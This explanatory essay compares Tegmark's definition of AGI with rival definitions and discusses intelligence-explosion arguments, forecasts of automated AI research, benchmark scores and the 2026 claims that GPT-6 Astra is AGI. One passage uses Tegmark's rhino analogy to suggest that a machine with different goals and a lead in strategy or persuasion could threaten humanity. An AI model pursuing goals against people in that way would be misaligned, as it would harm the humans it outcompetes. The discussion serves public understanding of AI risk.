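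Finally, an intelligence explosion requires that improvements not become harder to find too quickly. Suppose an AGI takes 12 months to design a successor that works twice as fast. If each later design is equally difficult, the successor needs 6 months, its own successor 3, and so on, so all the later generations arrive within two years of the start. If each design is twice as difficult as the last, every generation takes 12 months and the explosion doesn't happen.

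In the talk, Tegmark calls an intelligence explosion a controversial possibility, and in the book he describes his arguments about it as "frustratingly vague and unspecific". His story about Prometheus is much bolder. The economist Robin Hanson complains in *Tegmark's Book of Foom* that Prometheus redesigns itself four times in five hours and then learns other skills with little data or hardware. Hanson thinks this assumes an undiscovered general method for becoming smarter, whereas human students mostly learn specific skills and are bad at transferring them. His objection is a reason to doubt how fast Prometheus improves, but not to doubt the three-step argument.

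AI researchers were divided about an explosion too. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave about even odds to the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. But the median estimate was only 20 percent for a dramatic acceleration within two years of machines being able to do every task.

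Self-improvement could also start before AGI. A system that matched the best researchers at designing AI could begin the process even if it were worse than humans at other cognitive tasks. Tegmark recognizes this in the book, where the tipping point comes when machines can design AI, not when they can do everything humans can. In the talk, he places it later, when the rising water that represents AI's abilities "does reach AGI".

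In the early 2026 essay *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd thinks AI may automate AI research before it can do most other jobs, and puts the chance of this research being automated before 2029 at about 25 percent. The researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 leaned the other way. Asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose one in computing and mathematics. If Todd is right, anyone who waits for AGI before preparing for an intelligence explosion may be too late.

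Evidence on how much AI already speeds up AI research is mixed, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In a pilot study it describes, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20 percent among experts in forecasting AI and 8 percent among superforecasters, who are skilled at forecasting in general. The forecasters' estimates rose to 18 percent for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

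These are only forecasts, but they fit the argument above. Even AI that beats researchers at month-long projects might not triple the speed of progress, because experiments would still take time and computers would still cost money. The same report warns that decades of progress could happen in years if each advance that speeds up research also makes the next one easier.

### From matching humans to surpassing them

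Although Tegmark's "by definition" is too strong, AGI probably would be smarter than us in practice, because AI doesn't improve at all tasks evenly.

In early 2026, Todd described AI systems as superhuman at reading and recalling text but worse than almost all humans at managing projects that last more than a couple of days. Newer systems have different strengths and weaknesses, but any system becomes AGI only when its weakest ability reaches the human standard. Unless developers weaken its other abilities along the way, its strongest ones, such as arithmetic, will by then be far above that standard.

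How much this matters depends on which tasks the machine does better. In the talk, Tegmark compares us to the West African black rhino, which humans drove to extinction because we were smarter than the rhinos and had different goals. A machine that beat us only at arithmetic would have nothing like our advantage over rhinos. To threaten us in the same way, a machine would need a large lead in areas such as strategy, persuasion or inventing technology, or enough speed and copies to make up for lacking that lead. AGI might well have these advantages, but Tegmark's definition guarantees only that it would at least match us at every cognitive task.

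## Rival definitions and their verdicts on the AI of 2026

In September 2026, the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia each announced that AGI had arrived, without specifying a definition. The best-known alternatives to Tegmark's definition differ from it on which tasks count, which humans set the standard and whether a system has to pass every task. These differences matter a great deal for the systems of 2026, because they are excellent at some tasks and poor at others.

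### OpenAI's charter

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This is looser than Tegmark's definition because it counts only economically valuable work, and only most of that. A system could qualify even if it were very bad at comforting a friend. But the charter is stricter in requiring the system to be highly autonomous and to outperform humans rather than just match them.

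Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, object that economic value may not capture abilities such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence. They also think the charter implies that a system must be deployed to count as AGI. A machine might be able to do every accountant's job but produce none of the economic value if the law barred it from signing company accounts.

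"Most" is hard to measure too. If AI outperforms people at 60 percent of the tasks in an economy, but those tasks earn only 40 percent of all wages, the charter doesn't specify which figure counts. Wages also change as machines improve, because work that a machine does cheaply stops paying much. Clerks once made a living doing arithmetic by hand, but few people would now call that a large part of the economy. If the same happens to programming, AI could keep taking over jobs without getting much closer to "most economically valuable work".

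### Google DeepMind's levels

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind define several levels of AGI instead of one threshold. An "emerging" AGI does about as well as an unskilled person, or somewhat better, at a wide range of non-physical tasks. A "competent" AGI reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, an "expert" AGI the 90th and an "exceptional" AGI the 99th. A system that outperforms everyone is a superintelligence.

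The percentiles refer only to people who have the relevant skill. To be competent at writing English, a system has to match the median adult who is literate and fluent in English, not the median person on Earth. The comparison group therefore changes with the task. Tegmark's definition doesn't specify which humans a system must match.

Morris and colleagues expect the levels to require a system to pass a very high share of tasks, but probably not all of them, because individual people are bad at some tasks and still generally intelligent. They want testers to keep adding new tasks, and they think that once a system has passed enough of them, any undiscovered failure will be too unusual to matter in practice. Their "most" is therefore closer to the "nearly every" on the Future of Life Institute's web page than to a bare majority. They also treat the ability to learn new skills and to know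 when to ask for help as prerequisites for generality.

A separate scale rates autonomy from 0 (no AI) to 5 (an agent that acts entirely on its own), with tool, consultant, collaborator and expert in between. An exceptional AGI used only to answer questions would still be AGI by these levels and by Tegmark's definition, which doesn't mention autonomy, but perhaps not by OpenAI's charter.

In 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its competitors as emerging AGI. According to Todd, they still placed no system at the competent level in the 2025 update of their paper.

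### Shane Legg's two standards

One of the paper's authors is Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel. In 2007, Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had published a measure of intelligence that doesn't refer to humans at all:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its intelligence.
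- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward is limited. Each one responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates μ, so it measures how complex the environment is.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. One that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Simulating an ordinary office would take an enormous program, so doing well there adds almost nothing to the score.

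The formula covers far more tasks than Tegmark's definition does, but it sets no threshold for AGI, so it can rank two agents without determining whether either qualifies. Success in one environment can also make up for failure in another. The formula puts all minds on a single scale, which Tegmark thinks is a mistake. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because no algorithm can find K(μ) for every environment.

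When Legg predicts the arrival of AGI, he uses a human standard instead. His "minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. This is very close to Tegmark's definition if "humans" means typical people rather than exceptional ones. Legg has long put the chance of AGI by 2028 at roughly 50 percent.

### "A Definition of AGI"

In an October 2025 paper, Hendrycks, Tegmark and 31 co-authors define AGI as AI that at least equals the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They base their test for this on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities. Psychologists developed the theory from more than a century of test results by finding which scores tend to rise and fall together.

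The paper scores two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025, on ten broad abilities. Each ability is worth 10 percent of the total, and AGI requires 100 percent.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the Big Five personality traits | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4% | 10% |
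| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a three-city trip around limited flights | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what someone talked about yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Count the people in a picture | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0% | 6% |
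| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

As of August 2026, the definition's official website still listed only these two models.

Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, argue that ordinary engineering could fix most of GPT-5's shortcomings. For example, leading models did worse than most people on a visual IQ test, but scored 15 to 40 points higher when given the same puzzles as text. They apparently had more trouble seeing the puzzles than reasoning about them. The exception was long-term memory storage, which Khoja and Hiscott thought would take a breakthrough, because the models stopped learning once their training ended. Khoja, a co-author of the definition, gave a 50 percent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 percent by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030.

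The totals make the models look more balanced than they are. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes combining the scores with an exponent p that controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. If x₁ to x₁₀ are the percentages a model earns on each ability, the usual formula for such an average is

((x₁^p + … + x₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p).

With p = 1, the generalized mean of the ten scores is the ordinary average, 57 for GPT-5 and 27 for GPT-4. With p = ½, the results drop to about 49 and 15. As p approaches zero, both drop to zero because each model scored zero for memory storage. If p is very negative, the result is close to the lowest of the ten scores, which is the only one that matters under a rule like Tegmark's.

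The 2025 definition by Hendrycks and colleagues improves on the wording of *Life 3.0* by replacing "any cognitive task" with a list that examiners can work through, and "humans" with a well-educated person. It also separates mind from body more clearly. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that the definition leaves out six physical or sensory domains of the human model. The standard is higher than "well-educated" suggests, since the paper explains that a score of 100 percent means mastery of everything tested, not merely a college degree.

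In their new definition, Hendrycks and colleagues measure basic abilities, not "specialized economically valuable know-how", so a system could score 100 percent without being able to practice law or design AI. Tegmark's arguments about jobs and self-improvement therefore don't hold for AGI in this sense. They apply instead to two kinds of system that the paper names separately. "Replacement AI" does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical ones, and "Recursive AI" can do all of AI research and development by itself. Either could arrive before or after AGI.

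A fixed list of abilities is also easier to train for than an open-ended one. Hendrycks and colleagues try to prevent training to the test by specifying kinds of tasks instead of particular questions, so that examiners can reword questions or write new ones. A harder problem is that psychologists designed the original tests for people. Someone who can recall a short story after a delay can probably recall a conversation too, but a machine might manage one and not the other. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that researchers should check whether human tests suit computers before relying on them.

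Under Tegmark's 2017 wording, a machine that reliably finds your appointment in its notes has accomplished the task. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues instead tests for the underlying abilities. A model with a poor memory can compensate by keeping a huge amount of text in its context window, and one that misremembers facts can look them up. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and don't want them to count as the missing abilities. A LessWrong post, *a bad definition of agi*, objects that they switch off external tools for the long-term memory test, which a real AGI might fail as a result.

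Hendrycks and colleagues answer that the workarounds use a lot of computation and break down when a task requires days or weeks of accumulated context. They may well be right. But then the machine will fail at those tasks and won't count as AGI under the 2017 definition, so the older wording seems better on this point because it doesn't need a rule about tools.

None of this shows that Tegmark has dropped his definition. He co-authored a test of human-level AI with 32 other people, but they don't present it as a correction to *Life 3.0*.

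### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Brockman believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Three days later, Nvidia's Jensen Huang posted "AGI has arrived."

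Huang had made a similar claim in March, and that time he defined AGI. R&D World reports that he meant an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. A system could meet that definition with a single commercial success while failing at most of the tasks Tegmark has in mind.

The AGI Society, which has a conference and journal on AGI, compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man specified a test or a threshold, and that no test for AGI is generally accepted.

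Some of the strongest evidence for Astra comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions. Players have to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error, and people can solve all of the games. Astra's best score was 62.7 percent in one setup and 99.9 percent in another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the setups differ in what Astra can carry over from one request to the next. In the standard setup, which is the same for every company's models, Astra keeps only the notes it writes. In the other, the software also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning and compresses long conversations. The two best scores come from different reasoning settings, but that explains little of the gap. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard setup, for about $26,000, and 98.6 percent in the other, for about $17,000.

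The higher score is arguably the fairer comparison with people, who don't have to reconstruct their thinking from notes as they play. ARC Prize still believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup.

Astra also learned the games quickly. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and taken the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than that median on 96 percent of levels. This weakens the old complaint that machines need vastly more practice than people, though the count leaves out everything Astra learned in training. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games, unlike much of life, have fixed rules and definite goals.

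Other scores are harder to compare with a human standard. The AGI Society lists 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using computers. Very few people could match the FrontierMath score, but it's unclear from the percentage alone whether the OSWorld score is better or worse than a typical office worker's. According to the report, OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, came from a more capable internal model, while Astra formalized and checked the proof. Under Tegmark's definition, the other model's solution doesn't count as Astra's.

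### Disagreements about facts and about definitions

Some people think AGI arrived long before Astra. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas dates it to the first large language models. Those models were general even though they were barely articulate, unlike a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. More tests of Astra wouldn't resolve his disagreement with Tegmark, because he treats generality as separate from the level of performance and Tegmark requires both.

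A commentary in *Nature* in early 2026 argued that people set the bar for AGI too high: "We don't expect a physicist to match Einstein's insights" (quoted in Duraisamy, 2026, *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*). Duraisamy, who had previously called AGI a distraction, now thinks a "jagged" AGI exists, one that performs like an expert at some cognitive tasks and fails at others.

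The point about Einstein is a good reason not to use the best person alive as the standard, but a weaker reason to excuse failures at things nearly everyone can do, such as remembering last week's meeting. A "jagged" AGI that fails at such things isn't AGI by Tegmark's definition, even if he and Duraisamy agree about what it can do.

The consultancy Forrester makes the case for Astra in more detail. In August 2025, it had defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* finds that Astra just meets the first stage of this definition. It also concedes that what Astra learns "dies with the run", and that current models don't adapt to someone's preferences over months as a colleague would. By Tegmark's definition, these limitations mean that Astra isn't AGI.

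Critics of the September claims disagree about the standard. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and co-author of the 2025 definition, complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus also refers to a test he devised with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, in which passing eight of ten varied tasks would be strong evidence of generality, whereas the 2025 definition allows no failures. Joscha Bach, another AGI researcher, tells Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to read the entire internet, an objection to how AI learns rather than to what it can do.

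Goertzel told Musser that Astra was faster than him but did nothing he couldn't do himself. That doesn't count against Astra under Tegmark's definition, which requires Astra to match whatever Goertzel can do. But he also thinks it lacks a creative spark, and if he can produce ideas that it can't match, that would count against it.

Here is how the definitions apply to Astra on this evidence.

| Definition | Tasks | Human standard | Every task? | Astra |
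|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark, 2017 | cognitive | "humans", unspecified | yes | no, if Forrester is right about its memory |
| OpenAI's charter | economically valuable work | "humans", to be outperformed | most | unclear without a measure of its share of work |
| Morris and colleagues, competent AGI | non-physical, including learning | median skilled adult | most | depends on the share of tasks required |
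| Legg and Hutter | all computable environments | none | no pass mark | no yes-or-no answer |
| Legg's minimal AGI | typical human cognitive tasks | typical people | yes | doubtful, given what Forrester reports about its memory |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | ten abilities | well-educated adult | yes | not AGI if it scores zero for memory storage |

Tegmark doesn't seem to have responded publicly to the September claims. Whether an AI meets his 2017 wording depends on whether people still do better at any cognitive task. Memory over weeks is a good ability to test. Researchers could have Astra and a group of adults spend a month in the same unfamiliar office job, with whatever notes and files the job normally allows, then test how well each had learned the work. If the adults did better, Astra would fail Tegmark's definition, but Forrester could still call it AGI without contradiction.
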